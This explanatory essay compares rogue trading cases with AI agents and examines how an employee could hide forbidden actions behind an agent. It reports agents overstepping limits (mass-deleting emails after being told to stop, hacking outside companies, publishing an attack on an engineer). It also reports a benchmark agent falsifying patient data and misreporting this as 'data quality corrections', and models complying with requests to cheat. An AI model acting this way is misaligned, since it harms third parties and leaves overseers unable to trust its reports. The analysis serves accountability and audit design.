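# Hiding Unauthorized Actions Behind AI Agents, and What Rogue Trading Teaches About It

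## Rogue trading and AI agents, the background

Rogue trading is trading by an employee beyond what the employer has authorized, usually hidden with false records. A rogue trader has legitimate access, including a login and permission to trade, and uses it to make trades the employer would stop if anyone there saw them. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools with limited supervision. Like a trader, it has a login and acts on someone else's behalf. Because of this similarity, people who worry about agents have started to read the history of rogue traders.

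Banks define unauthorized trading in writing. Macquarie, an Australian bank that had a case in its London branch, included in its definition trading outside its internal policies, limits, risk tolerances or acceptable losses; trading that breached bans on fraud, market manipulation and insider dealing; and trading on a client's account without the client's permission. The wording comes from the *Final Notice* (2024) in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the bank.

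In practice, managers may tolerate trading outside a trader's assignment. *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the French bank Société Générale's inspectors, found that a manager had tolerated bets that the trader Jérôme Kerviel opened and closed within the day, although they were unrelated to his assignment. Kerviel said afterwards that his superiors turned a blind eye while he made money. The inspectors concluded that his superiors knew neither the size of his hidden positions nor how he hid them. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a manager can tolerate small breaches without knowing about a €49 billion one.

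### How a trade passes through a bank

A trading bank divides its work among a front, a middle and a back office. Promontory Financial Group and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz's *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c* (2002), on the investigation of the currency trader John Rusnak, describes this usual arrangement at his employer Allfirst, a Baltimore bank that belonged to Allied Irish Banks. The front office traded. The middle office measured risk and reported on whether traders kept within their limits. The back office processed, confirmed, settled and booked the trades.

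Suppose a trader buys yen from a bank in Tokyo for delivery in three months. He agrees the price and enters the trade in the booking system, the software his bank uses to calculate risk and profit. The middle office takes his position from that system, compares it with his limits and checks the profit he reports. At Macquarie, for example, traders sent an estimate of the day's profit or loss every evening, and a product control team compared it with the positions on the books. The back office asks the Tokyo bank whether it has the same trade on its books, a step called confirmation. On the due date, the back office settles the trade by exchanging the money with the Tokyo bank.

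The back office also reconciles records, which means comparing two separate records of the same activity. A mismatch between them is called a break. Macquarie's operations staff did this daily for futures, comparing the traders' system with a clearing system that took its data directly from the exchanges.

Nearly everything in this chain depends on what the trader entered. If he records a fake sale alongside a real purchase, the software offsets one against the other and shows no risk. The fake sale goes unnoticed until somebody asks the supposed buyer about it, or until payment is due and doesn't arrive. Much of the skill in rogue trading is in choosing fake trades that delay both the inquiry and the payment date.

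### The usual course of a case

Rusnak's case began with an ordinary bad bet in about 1997, when he bought a large amount of yen for future delivery and the yen fell. He hid the loss with invented options. An option is a right to buy or sell at a fixed price, for which the buyer pays a premium. He entered the options in pairs, on the same currency, at the same price and with the same supposed counterparty in Tokyo or Singapore. Allfirst had supposedly received a large premium for one and paid an identical premium for the other, so no cash had to move. The option Allfirst had "sold" expired the same day and dropped off the books. The one it had "bought" ran for about a month, during which the balance sheet listed it as a valuable asset that offset the loss. When it expired, he replaced it with another invented option.

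A trader who hides a loss can't report it, so he can only get rid of it by winning the money back, which takes bigger bets. Davis (1995) wrote in *The Independent* that Nick Leeson, who ran the Singapore futures business of the British bank Barings, "doubled up his bets - and then doubled them again". Losses hidden this way grow quickly. Allfirst's cumulative loss was $89.8 million at the end of 1999, $300.8 million a year later and $674 million a year after that. The Chancellor of the Exchequer told Parliament that Barings' losses were more than £20 million at the end of 1993, more than £200 million at the end of 1994, and £827 million after the collapse in February 1995 (Hansard, 1995).

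Kerviel, by contrast, at first had to hide a profit. His unauthorized bets made €1.5 billion in 2007, more than anyone could have earned doing his job within its limits. In one pair of fake entries, dated March 1, 2007, he recorded buying 2,266,500 SolarWorld shares at €63 and selling the same number at €53, which created a fictitious loss of €22.7 million and left no open position. In January 2008, the bank lost €6.4 billion closing his last position. The usual figure of €4.9 billion is the loss after subtracting the earlier profit.

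The reward in these cases was mostly indirect. Société Générale's inspectors found no sign that Kerviel had taken money out of the bank, though higher declared earnings improved the bonus he could hope for. Rusnak's bonus was in effect 30 percent of his net trading profits above five times his salary. The trader also does not have to be senior. The FCA's *MBL fined £13m for serious control failures* describes Macquarie's Travis Klein, who recorded more than 400 fictitious trades to hide his losses, as relatively junior.

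The table below draws on the inquiries already named and on two other sources. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) summarizes the official British inquiry, and the *Final Notice* (2012) on the Swiss bank UBS comes from the FSA, the regulator that preceded the FCA. The duration for UBS is a minimum because it covers only the period for which the FSA penalized the bank.

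| Case | Loss | How long concealment lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barings, 1995 | £827 million (£927 million with the cost of closing positions) | About 2½ years | Markets moved against the hidden positions and the bank collapsed |
| Allfirst, 2002 | $691.2 million | About 5 years | Back-office staff telephoned the supposed counterparties |
| Société Générale, 2008 | €4.9 billion | About 2½ years | A capital calculation drew attention to some trades, and the bank contacted the supposed counterparty |
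| UBS, 2011 | $2.3 billion | At least 3½ months | UBS became aware of the trading, and police arrested the trader the same day |
| Macquarie, 2022 | About $57.8 million | 20 months | A routine report flagged a limit breach, and the trader confessed |

These accounts have gaps. Leeson declined to cooperate with the British inquiry. Rusnak refused to speak to the Allfirst investigators, who had about thirty days and said they needed more. The inspectors who investigated Société Générale's loss worked for the bank itself. The evidence therefore shows more about which checks failed than about what the traders were thinking.

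The list also includes only traders who were caught. Kerviel had no hidden positions in stock indexes on December 31, 2007. If he had stopped then, his bank would have had a very large unexplained profit and perhaps no scandal. Nobody can count the traders who recovered their losses and let the false entries lapse, so we can't use the five cases to estimate how often concealment succeeds.

### What an AI agent is, and what people hand over to it

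An AI agent works in a loop. Someone gives it a task in ordinary language, and the model chooses a step, such as searching a mailbox or running a command. The surrounding software carries out the step and returns the result, and the model chooses the next one. The loop continues until the task is finished or somebody intervenes. Unlike a chatbot that explains how to place an order, an agent with the right access can place the order itself.

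An agent's deployer is the organization that puts it to work and gives it access to systems. Its principal is the person it acts for, who can instruct or configure it. If a company gives its sales manager an agent to keep order records up to date, the company is the deployer and the manager is the principal.

The two of them give the agent instructions, which include the manager's requests and any standing rules the company has written. They also give it credentials, the passwords or digital keys that let it into the order database. The agent may have its own account or work through the manager's, and the database records whichever account it uses. The agent also has tools, which are functions such as reading customers' emails, creating order records, or sending invoices. Many agents also have memory, notes that carry over from one session to the next, so something the manager mentioned in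 March can still affect how the agent books an order in June.

An AI agent's credentials and tools determine what it can do. A company can write "never delete a record" into the instructions, but an agent with a delete function and a valid password can still delete records. Henley Business School's *What do the latest "rogue AI" security incidents mean for businesses?* makes much the same point to managers, who now have to shift their attention from what a model can know to what it has the power to do.

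Incidents show more than adoption figures about how much power deployers and users grant agents in late 2026, because most incidents reveal a permission that somebody had granted. Meyer, in *When AI Goes Rogue*, cites a finding from early in the year by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, that 40 percent of organizations already had agents in production, but this doesn't measure how much each agent may do. Fortune (2026) reported in March that an agent belonging to Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, deleted her emails in bulk and carried on after she had repeatedly told it to stop. Another agent submitted code to a software project and, when an engineer rejected the code, published an attack on him. The first agent must have had deletion rights over a working mailbox, and the second had somewhere to publish. These are single cases, and the permissions may well have been granted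 more carelessly than most.

An agent can also go beyond what anyone intended. Brangham and Norris reported for the American broadcaster PBS that hundreds of OpenAI's agents violated their restrictions and hacked into another company without being told to.

### Two ways to be the rogue

Q McCallum has drawn the comparison with rogue traders most directly, in an essay that the publisher O'Reilly reprinted. McCallum calls the danger "Rogue Operator Threat" rather than naming it after agents, because any automated system could pose the same risk. Traders and agents both act for a business, and both need some independence to be useful. McCallum expects that companies, in their rush to deploy agents, will give them more leeway than the work requires and watch them too little. Agents will operate in every kind of company, not just the investment banks where rogue traders operate, so there could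 be more cases and more money at stake.

The useful part of the essay is its distinction between damage that people notice at once, as when an agent deletes emails or wipes a live database, and damage that builds up over months. McCallum is more concerned with the second kind, and gives the example of an agent that creates records of sales orders that don't exist. Such records could go unnoticed until a budget review or an investor's due diligence forces somebody to check them against actual sales. Rusnak's options stayed on Allfirst's books in much the same way. McCallum therefore proposes giving agents a narrow scope of authority, monitoring them, requiring human approval above some rate of activity (more than ten orders an hour, for instance), and replacing them periodically.

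The comparison is weaker on motive. Leeson and Rusnak hid losses because exposure would have ended their careers, and they adapted as colleagues asked questions. McCallum doesn't explain why an agent would invent orders or keep defending them. Motive hardly matters for the essay's purpose, since an uncorrected error can be as expensive as a fraud, but it matters a good deal when choosing controls, because a check that catches an error may do little against someone trying to get around it.

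The example can be changed so that a human has the motive. A sales manager who is short of the quarterly target tells the agent to record orders that no customer has placed. The false records are the same as in McCallum's example, and the same due diligence might expose them, but here a human used the agent to create them deliberately. Replacing the agent would achieve nothing, because the manager could give the new one the same instruction.

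Kerviel may have had a person helping him hide his trades. A trading assistant in the middle office entered almost 15 percent of the fictitious ones. When a colleague queried a discrepancy in July 2007, the assistant asked Kerviel for an explanation and passed it on unchanged. The inspectors saw signs of collusion but could not question the assistant during the criminal investigation, and left the matter to the courts. They also thought that managing so many false trades probably added a lot of work to Kerviel's legitimate job. An AI agent could do this kind of clerical work for anyone with the access to direct it, and that person would not need to win over a colleague first.

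An August commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that the phrase "going rogue" is convenient for AI companies because it draws attention away from human responsibility. The commentary criticized the companies that build the models, but such language would help the sales manager in the same way. "The agent did it" is a believable excuse because agents have done such things without anyone asking.

McCallum asks how a company can protect itself from its agents. The sales manager's case raises a different question, which is whether a person inside the company can use an agent to do something forbidden and then make the act hard to trace or let the blame fall on the agent. The bank inquiries are more relevant to this second question, because the rogue in every one of them was a person with a valid login who worked through the employer's own systems.

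## What it means to hide an action behind an agent

People can hide their actions behind other people as well as behind machines. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe a university department chair who wants to abolish a field of study without angering the colleagues who work in it. She has the power to do it herself, but she gives the decision to a committee whose members she knows want the same thing. When people complain, she answers that the committee decided.

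Rubel and his co-authors call this agency laundering. A person launders her agency when five conditions hold: (1) she is morally responsible for some area; (2) she ensures that another person, process or thing helps cause what happens there; (3) she credits this delegate with qualities such as neutrality or reliability; (4) this obscures how much she caused herself; and (5) she therefore fails to account for events she should answer for.

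Unlike the chair, who was entitled to make the decision she disowned, a rogue trader is forbidden to act and so needs the act to be hard to see or trace, as well as an excuse. Hiding an action behind an agent therefore means using the agent to do something forbidden in a way that removes the evidence of who caused it or what that person intended. This gives the person deniability, meaning they can credibly say they did not intend, order or know about the action.

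Even long guidance on agents can leave out the person who hides an action behind one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines how groups of agents fail but explicitly excludes failures where a human principal breaks the agreed rules.

### A treasury analyst and €30 million

Suppose an American manufacturer must pay its European suppliers €10 million in three months. If the euro rises before then, the bill in dollars rises too. The company therefore lets a treasury analyst hedge by fixing today the dollar price of the euros it will need. She uses an AI agent that places the orders on a trading platform and records them in the company's ledger. Company policy allows hedges but forbids bets on exchange rates.

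The analyst expects the euro to rise and has the agent buy €40 million. Of that, €10 million is a hedge. The other €30 million is speculation, on which the company gains or loses $300,000 for each cent the euro rises or falls against the dollar. All €40 million appears in the ledger as cover for supplier bills, but €30 million of those bills don't exist.

Some weeks later an auditor notices that the company has bought far more euros than it could owe anyone. He now has four things to find out:

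1. Which credential acted?
2. Which agent acted?
3. Which person caused the action?
4. What did that person intend?

### Why one answer doesn't supply the next

The trading platform's records show which account placed the orders, but not who or what was using it. Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only, had this weakness in an extreme form. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, explains that anyone with an access key could post as any registered agent. A post carried an agent's name whether software or a human had written it.

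Several agents may also share an account, and an agent may start copies of itself to divide up the work. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection and brings in other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because something in the group has used a defense contractor's network without permission. The small agents that probed the nearby networks no longer exist, and nobody can identify the agent that approved the connection.

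Arbel and his co-authors distinguish "thin" identification, which ties an AI's action to a human principal, from "thick" identification, which sorts AI systems into separate, lasting agents with coherent goals. Sometimes the auditor needs only the thin kind. If every agent in the treasury takes instructions only from the analyst, the auditor can trace the purchase of euros to the analyst without knowing which copy made it.

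If several people can instruct the agent, the auditor needs more. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) defines agent attribution as determining the operator responsible for deploying an agent, and its proposed method leads to a customer account at the company that hosts the model. That would greatly help the victim of a scam call, but it may not help the auditor, since the account could well belong to his own employer. He has to choose among the analyst, her manager, a colleague who covered for her, and the engineer who wrote the agent's standing rules.

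Suppose he establishes that it was the analyst. She may still have typed the wrong number.

In one of the incidents described earlier, an agent published an attack on a software engineer after he rejected its code. The case shows how far an inquiry can get without settling what the person behind the agent intended. The engineer, Scott Shambaugh, helps maintain the plotting library Matplotlib and collected the evidence in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He knew from the start which account and agent were involved; the agent went by MJ Rathbun. Its activity record showed 59 hours of continuous work, and it published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the agent was running by itself, but he conceded that somebody could have told it beforehand to hit back at anyone who got in its way.

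According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February 2026 and described the project as a "social experiment". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human had posed as an AI. He had no logs of the agent's activity beyond what it did on GitHub, the site where it submitted its code.

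### How much behavior can reveal

An outsider may at best be able to estimate the odds that a human directed an agent's action. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) gives an argument for this, using posts on Moltbook as its example. An observer can see only a post's text, timing, community, votes and replies. For any post that an agent produced unprompted, somebody could have privately told the agent to write about that topic, in that style, at about that time, and the observer would have seen the same things. Nobody can therefore work out from those observations whether a human directed the post.

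Zerhoudi and colleagues call this a conjecture. It rules out certainty, but one explanation can still be more likely than another that fits the same facts. They allow an exception for speed, because an agent that reacts to unexpected news faster than anyone could have written an instruction probably acted alone, though a slow reaction proves nothing. They also assume that the observer can't see the agent's private instructions, but the auditor may be able to, because he works for the company that runs the agent.

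Li is more optimistic about timing. Many Moltbook agents were scheduled to check every few hours whether to post, so an irregular rhythm suggests that somebody was prompting the agent by hand. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 percent had a ratio below 0.5, which Li treats as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8 percent had a ratio above 1, a sign of human influence in Li's reading. A 44-hour shutdown provided a check, because operators had to reconnect their agents afterwards. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular rhythms, compared with 36.9 percent overall.

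This is decent evidence about whether a person was at the keyboard, but much weaker evidence about whether a person directed the action. *When Agents Talk* (2026), another study of Moltbook, notes that people write the configuration files that set each agent's beliefs and posting rules. If the treasury analyst put her bet into the agent's standing instructions, the agent might buy euros at exactly eight every morning, and it would look autonomous by Li's measure.

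### What goes missing

There are several ways to hide behind an agent, and each leaves the auditor without a different piece of evidence.

**Shared or borrowed credentials** keep the auditor from linking an account to a person. Five people in the treasury may know the agent's password, or the analyst may have used the agent of a colleague on vacation. An outsider who stole the password would leave the same account name in the records, so the auditor has to check where the login came from and who stood to gain. Some outsiders don't need a password. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) recounts a case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026) in which a false display name was enough to get administrator access.

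Someone who gives an agent **a vague goal** never mentions the forbidden act. The analyst tells the agent that currency results must be $1 million better by the end of the quarter and gives it access to the ledger. She doesn't tell it to speculate or ask how it will reach the target. The department chair did much the same when she appointed a committee whose decision she could predict.

This works only if the goal predictably leads to the act, which it often does with some models. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave twelve models 40 work tasks, each with a target that conflicted with the rules. In one task, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 in the database qualified. An agent running on the model Minimax-M2.7 overwrote the lab results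 of the other 25 and reported that it had applied "data quality corrections". Nobody had asked it to falsify data, and its instructions were to recruit only patients who met the medical criteria.

The share of runs with an intentional violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8 percent for Grok-4.20, and was at least 25 percent for most of the models. Models broke the rules even when the prompt described the target as desirable but didn't insist on it. Grok-4.20 did so in 56.4 percent of those runs. We can't infer from these figures how often agents falsify records at work, because the researchers built loopholes into some of the tasks and only four of the 40 were financial. Several of the models also now have successors.

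The differences between models matter for the definition, though, because the same request for better results may be harmless with one agent and close to an order to cheat with another. Whether the analyst is hiding behind the agent depends on what she knew about it. If she had no reason to expect false entries, the agent acted on its own.

If the analyst **splits the task**, no single record shows the whole task. One agent updates the forecast of supplier bills, another buys euros to match the forecast, and a third files the entries, so each record looks routine. Criminals can use people this way too. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes an AI agent that hires people for separate errands, such as renting storage space and buying tickets to a sporting event, without telling them that they are part of a terrorist attack. The law calls someone who unknowingly takes part in a crime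 an innocent agent.

Scattered records are weak evidence of concealment by themselves, because agents also divide up work when nobody has anything to hide. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several providers, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing, but people also switch models for price or quality. The auditor has to combine the records and find out who arranged the split.

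Finally, the analyst can **blame a malfunction**. She says that she asked for €10 million and the agent bought €40 million. The auditor may know the account, the agent and the person, and still lack evidence of what the agent would have done without her. Such errors do happen. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes* (2026) reports that a trading bot mistakenly sent $250,000 instead of a small tip. The agent's own explanation won't settle the matter because, as Cheong and colleagues note, the reasoning a model writes out does not faithfully record how it reached its answer. The analyst also doesn't need to prepare this excuse before the day the auditor calls.

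### Changing the facts

The surplus €30 million could have arisen without the analyst hiding anything. The position is the same in every case in the table, and only the analyst's role differs.

| Explanation | What the analyst did | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| She hid a bet behind the agent | Ordered the extra euros, or set up the agent so that it would buy them | Her instruction or setting; a benefit to her; invented bills that match the bet |
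| Honest error | Typed 40 instead of 10, or gave a clear order that the agent misread | The agent makes the same mistake when somebody reruns the task; she reported the problem when she saw it |
| An outsider hijacked the agent | Gave it ordinary work | A login from an unknown place; an email or web page with planted instructions that the agent read |
| The agent acted on its own | Asked for a hedge and nothing more | Complete instructions with no such request or hint in them; steps by which the agent got from the hedge to the bet |

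The analyst hid her speculation by inventing bills. If she had bought €40 million and entered €30 million of it as speculation, she would have broken the policy without hiding anything, and anyone who read the ledger could have caught her.

An honest error can also turn into concealment. Suppose the agent really does misread the order. Three days later the analyst notices, sees that the surplus is already $600,000 in profit, and keeps quiet. When her manager asks why the company holds so many euros, she has the agent add some supplier bills to explain them. An investigator who looked only at the original order would clear her, so he also has to examine what she did after she noticed the error.

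People are hardest to classify when they don't notice that their agent is doing something wrong. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous theoretical paper, describes a hypothetical investor whose trading agent has learned from three years of her transactions to act as she would. The agent starts to exploit less-informed traders. She may be able to see the trades, but they feel like her own competent decisions, so she doesn't think to stop them. She isn't hiding behind the agent, because she doesn't realize there is anything to hide. The theory hasn't been tested, so it doesn't show how common such people are. But a dishonest analyst could claim the same thing, and an auditor would find it hard to disprove.

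### The argument, premise by premise

The case for taking this seriously has four premises:

1. Agents act with real authority.
2. Records often don't show the instruction behind an agent's action.
3. Agents make real errors, so "the agent did it" is a believable excuse.
4. Some people will take advantage of this.

If all four are true, some people will use agents to do forbidden things, and some of them will escape blame, though not necessarily many.

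The agent's authority to act is the least controversial part, because agents already place orders, delete data and publish material. A company can withhold that authority by letting the agent only prepare orders, which someone other than the analyst must approve, since her own approval would not help.

The premise about records is supported more by reasoning than by measurement. Cheong and colleagues argue that developers designed the existing monitoring data for debugging rather than for legal accountability. They write that without internal logs or prompts, an outsider could hardly tell whether a harmful result came from negligence, recklessness or a calculated choice. They are writing about the companies that build agents, but the same applies to the people who use agents. Chocron and colleagues add that the evidence is usually split between the party harmed, which sees what the agent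 did, and the company that hosts the model, which sees the requests and the account. Neither can connect the agent's actions to the requests and the account by itself.

There is plenty of evidence that agents misbehave without anyone intending it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted AI systems it was testing had hacked into three outside companies undetected. In an incident that Cheong and colleagues cite, another agent reset an entire mail server to delete one email.

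People also seem willing to put some of the blame on the AI. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a human and an AI that had both contributed to a hack. In scenarios with a medium degree of agency, they put more blame on whichever one carried out the hacking. That would suit an analyst who gives a loose instruction and leaves the rest to the agent. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), some mock jurors assigned some of the fault to the AI system.

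However, honest mistakes should sometimes hurt the analyst and sometimes help her. If the agent overbuys only when she expects the euro to rise, and adds matching bills every time, the excuse becomes less believable with each repetition.

The premise that some employees will hide unauthorized actions behind AI agents is an extrapolation, because none of the evidence here involves an employee doing so. Leeson, Rusnak and Kerviel all exploited weaknesses in their employers' systems, and experiments on delegated cheating suggest that people are more willing to cheat through a machine when they can give it a general goal. Still, it would be surprising if nobody used a method that was available to millions of employees.

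### The objection from transcripts

The strongest reason to doubt all this is that instructions to an agent usually leave a written record, whereas a spoken order to a human assistant leaves only two people's memories. Société Générale's inspectors could not question Kerviel's trading assistant. If Kerviel had used an AI agent instead, they could have looked for his messages to it.

The company that hosts the model may also have a copy. Chocron and colleagues assume that it logs the input, output, time, session and account for every call to the model. On this view, agents make rogue trading harder to hide, and a fraudster would do better to use human accomplices.

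The objection is right for the crudest version of the treasury example, in which the company runs the agent and logs its conversations. If the analyst uses her own login to tell the agent to buy an extra €30 million and invent the bills, the transcript will show that she gave those instructions. It would also protect an honest analyst, because it would show that she had asked for €10 million.

But the company must make several arrangements before anything goes wrong. It must keep the transcript for as long as a concealment might last. Rusnak's lasted about five years, while Chocron and colleagues assume only that hosting companies keep their logs for a limited time. It must prevent the analyst from editing or deleting the transcript, and make sure the login identifies her rather than her whole department. It must also record everything she can use to steer the agent, including its memory,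 its configuration files and the documents she leaves for it to read.

Shambaugh had almost none of this. MJ Rathbun's operator controlled the machine the agent ran on and decided what to release. The operator published the agent's "soul document", the file that set its personality, but Shambaugh could not rule out that the document was made up. The file included an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" had first appeared or changed.

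An employer is in a stronger position than Shambaugh was, since it can require its staff to use agents that it runs and logs. But if an employee secretly runs a model on a private computer, the employer can't count on a hosting company's records. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from the scope of their method.

Even a perfect transcript would not settle what someone meant by a vague goal. MJ Rathbun's operator recalled sending replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". A complete log of such messages would show who was in charge but very little about what they wanted. The treasury auditor would likewise read that the analyst had asked for results to improve by $1 million, a normal request. To find out what she intended, he would have to look at what she knew about the agent, whether she checked its work, and what she did when she saw the position.

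## Whether people cheat more when a machine acts for them

Economists studied how people avoid responsibility for selfish choices well before AI agents existed. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) let volunteers either take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. About three quarters chose the equal split. In a second version, the volunteers knew their own payments but not the stranger's, which they could look up for free by clicking a button. Almost half didn't click. When taking the $6 would in fact have left the stranger $1, fewer than four in ten chose the equal split. The economists called this "moral wiggle room", because many volunteers were fair only when they couldn't avoid knowing how the selfish choice would affect the stranger.

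People who delegate can similarly get a selfish result without telling an agent to be selfish. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) let participants choose agents to divide money for them. According to a summary in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2022), the participants tended to choose whoever would give away the least. Delegation doesn't always have this effect, though. The 2022 study found that people cooperated more through artificial agents in a game where a group risks losing its money unless its members contribute enough.

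Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) studied whom people blame for a delegated decision. One player could divide money fairly or unfairly, or let a second player decide, and the people who lost out could pay to punish either of them. When the second player made the unfair choice, that player received most of the punishment, and the first player largely escaped it.

It is less clear whether delegating to a machine deflects blame as well as delegating to a person does. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) found some sign that observers judge a delegator more leniently after a bad outcome if the delegate was artificial, although the delegators in that experiment didn't exploit this. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) instead found that participants held a human more responsible for a morally bad outcome when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. In one experiment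 in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants blamed the human more than the AI even when the AI had ordered the human to hack bank accounts. An employee who expects the agent to take the blame may therefore be wrong, but that won't deter anyone who finds out only afterwards.

### The die and the dial

The main evidence on cheating through machines comes from the 13 experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). The first two of the paper's four main studies used a standard test of honesty. American volunteers watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on, up to six cents for a 6. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents and a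 report of ten sixes paid 60.

In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report for themselves or to have a simple program report for them. Those with a program instructed it in one of three ways.

| How the participant reported | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Every report matched the roll | About 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number on the die | Every rule matched the roll | About 75% |
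| By choosing one of three sets of example reports to train the program | Choosing the set in which reports matched rolls | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | Choosing "maximize accuracy" | About 15% |

The second study had 801 participants. The 596 in the three program groups could use the program or report for themselves, and the shares were almost the same among those who used it. The press figures are therefore right. The two results for the dial were 84 and 88 percent, and Scientific American gave the higher one as its figure for cheating through a goal.

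The researchers counted only one of the dial's seven settings as honest. Somebody who left it near the middle as a reasonable compromise was classed as a partial cheat, whereas somebody writing rules had to enter a false number on purpose to be classed as a cheat. Some of the drop from 75 to 15 percent may therefore come from the scoring. It can't explain the whole drop, because the main results also held when the researchers analyzed the reported numbers instead of these categories, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

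Köbis and colleagues had expected people to be less honest with the examples and the dial, since neither requires spelling out the lie. They hadn't expected honesty to drop with written rules, where the lie is as explicit as it would be in person. In *Tempted to cheat?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, the researchers attribute a large rise in cheating to delegation alone, but by their own figures it accounts for about 20 percentage points, and the dial for up to 60 more.

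The researchers also predicted that more people would delegate when they could be vague, but about half delegated whichever method was on offer. In the later studies, 74 percent said they would rather do such a task themselves next time, including most of those who had cheated. Participants took advantage of a vague instruction when they had one, but they didn't seek it out. That looks more like an employee who drifts into cheating than one who starts using an agent in order to cheat. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite some evidence the other way. In experiments by Cohn and colleagues, people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person, and dishonest people preferred the machine. But the machine in those experiments wasn't acting for the participants.

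### Instructions in plain language

Office workers usually give an AI agent written instructions, as they would a colleague, rather than setting a dial. In the third study, 390 people each wrote one instruction for a human agent and one for a chatbot, telling each how to report die rolls for them. Going by what the writers said they wanted, 25 percent of the instructions asked for some cheating. The researchers found no evidence that people asked for more cheating from the chatbot than from the human.

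Independent readers judged that 40 percent of the instructions asked for full or partial cheating. They agreed with the writers on how many asked for full cheating, but saw partial cheating in 25 percent of the instructions, while the writers admitted it in only 10 percent. One participant wrote, "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income." Another, quoted by Scientific American, told the machine to do what it thought right, but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". An auditor who reads an employee's messages to an AI agent should expect similar disagreement over whether the employee asked for partial cheating.

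The second of those comes from the fourth study, which replaced the die with a tax. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then had to declare their income, knowing that 35 percent of whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross. On average, the 695 people in the analysis wanted human agents to declare 85.0 percent of their income and machines to declare 82.9 percent. Köbis and colleagues point out that two percentage points would be a lot of money for a tax authority, but the difference is still small, and neither the human readers nor GPT-4 could detect it in the wording.

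The large effect appears when people can set a goal on a dial, and it nearly disappears when they write instructions to a machine the same way they would to a human. The second comparison seems closer to how people use agents in offices, but an employee can still write a sentence that sets a goal as the dial does. The treasury analyst did this when she asked for results to improve by $1 million.

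### Whether the agent obeys

To test whether people would follow dishonest instructions, Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 more people to act as agents in the die task and offered them a bonus for reporting what the instruction writer wanted. Many gave up the bonus and reported honestly. Across the die and tax tasks, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions that asked for full cheating.

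The machines complied much more often than the humans did. In the die task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 98 percent of these instructions and Llama 3.3 followed 79 percent. In the tax task the four models complied about 60 percent of the time, possibly because tax evasion resembles the wrongdoing that developers train models to avoid. The gap between machines and humans remained when the researchers swapped the instructions meant for each, so the wording didn't cause it.

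The models' greater compliance could increase cheating even if people became no more willing to ask for it. Out of 100 blatant orders to cheat, the human agents would carry out 25 to 40 and the models 60 to 95. The gap may be narrower at work. The human agents in the experiment were strangers whom the person giving the orders couldn't promote or dismiss, and a junior employee, such as Kerviel's trading assistant, might find it harder to refuse. But a colleague who refuses could also report the order, which the human agents in the experiment had no way to do.

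The researchers then tried three warnings. The first was a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, the second was a specific reminder that misreporting the die is dishonest, and the third prohibited the model from misreporting the die under any circumstances. They placed each warning either in the system prompt, which holds the deployer's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's message.

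In the die task, GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating under all six combinations. The other three models still cheated in most cases unless the prohibition came at the end of the user's message. Warnings worked somewhat better in the tax task, though the specific reminder had no detectable effect in the system prompt.

An employer controls the system prompt, where the warnings were less effective, and a dishonest employee won't add a prohibition to a request to cheat. Software can add one to each request automatically, as the researchers did, but the wording that worked named the exact lie. To forbid the agent to invent supplier bills, a company would have to foresee that somebody might try it.

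### Models of 2026

All four of those models are now old. Tests of newer models show that compliance depends heavily on the model and on the form of the request, but they use different tasks, so they can't show whether compliance in the die or tax task has fallen.

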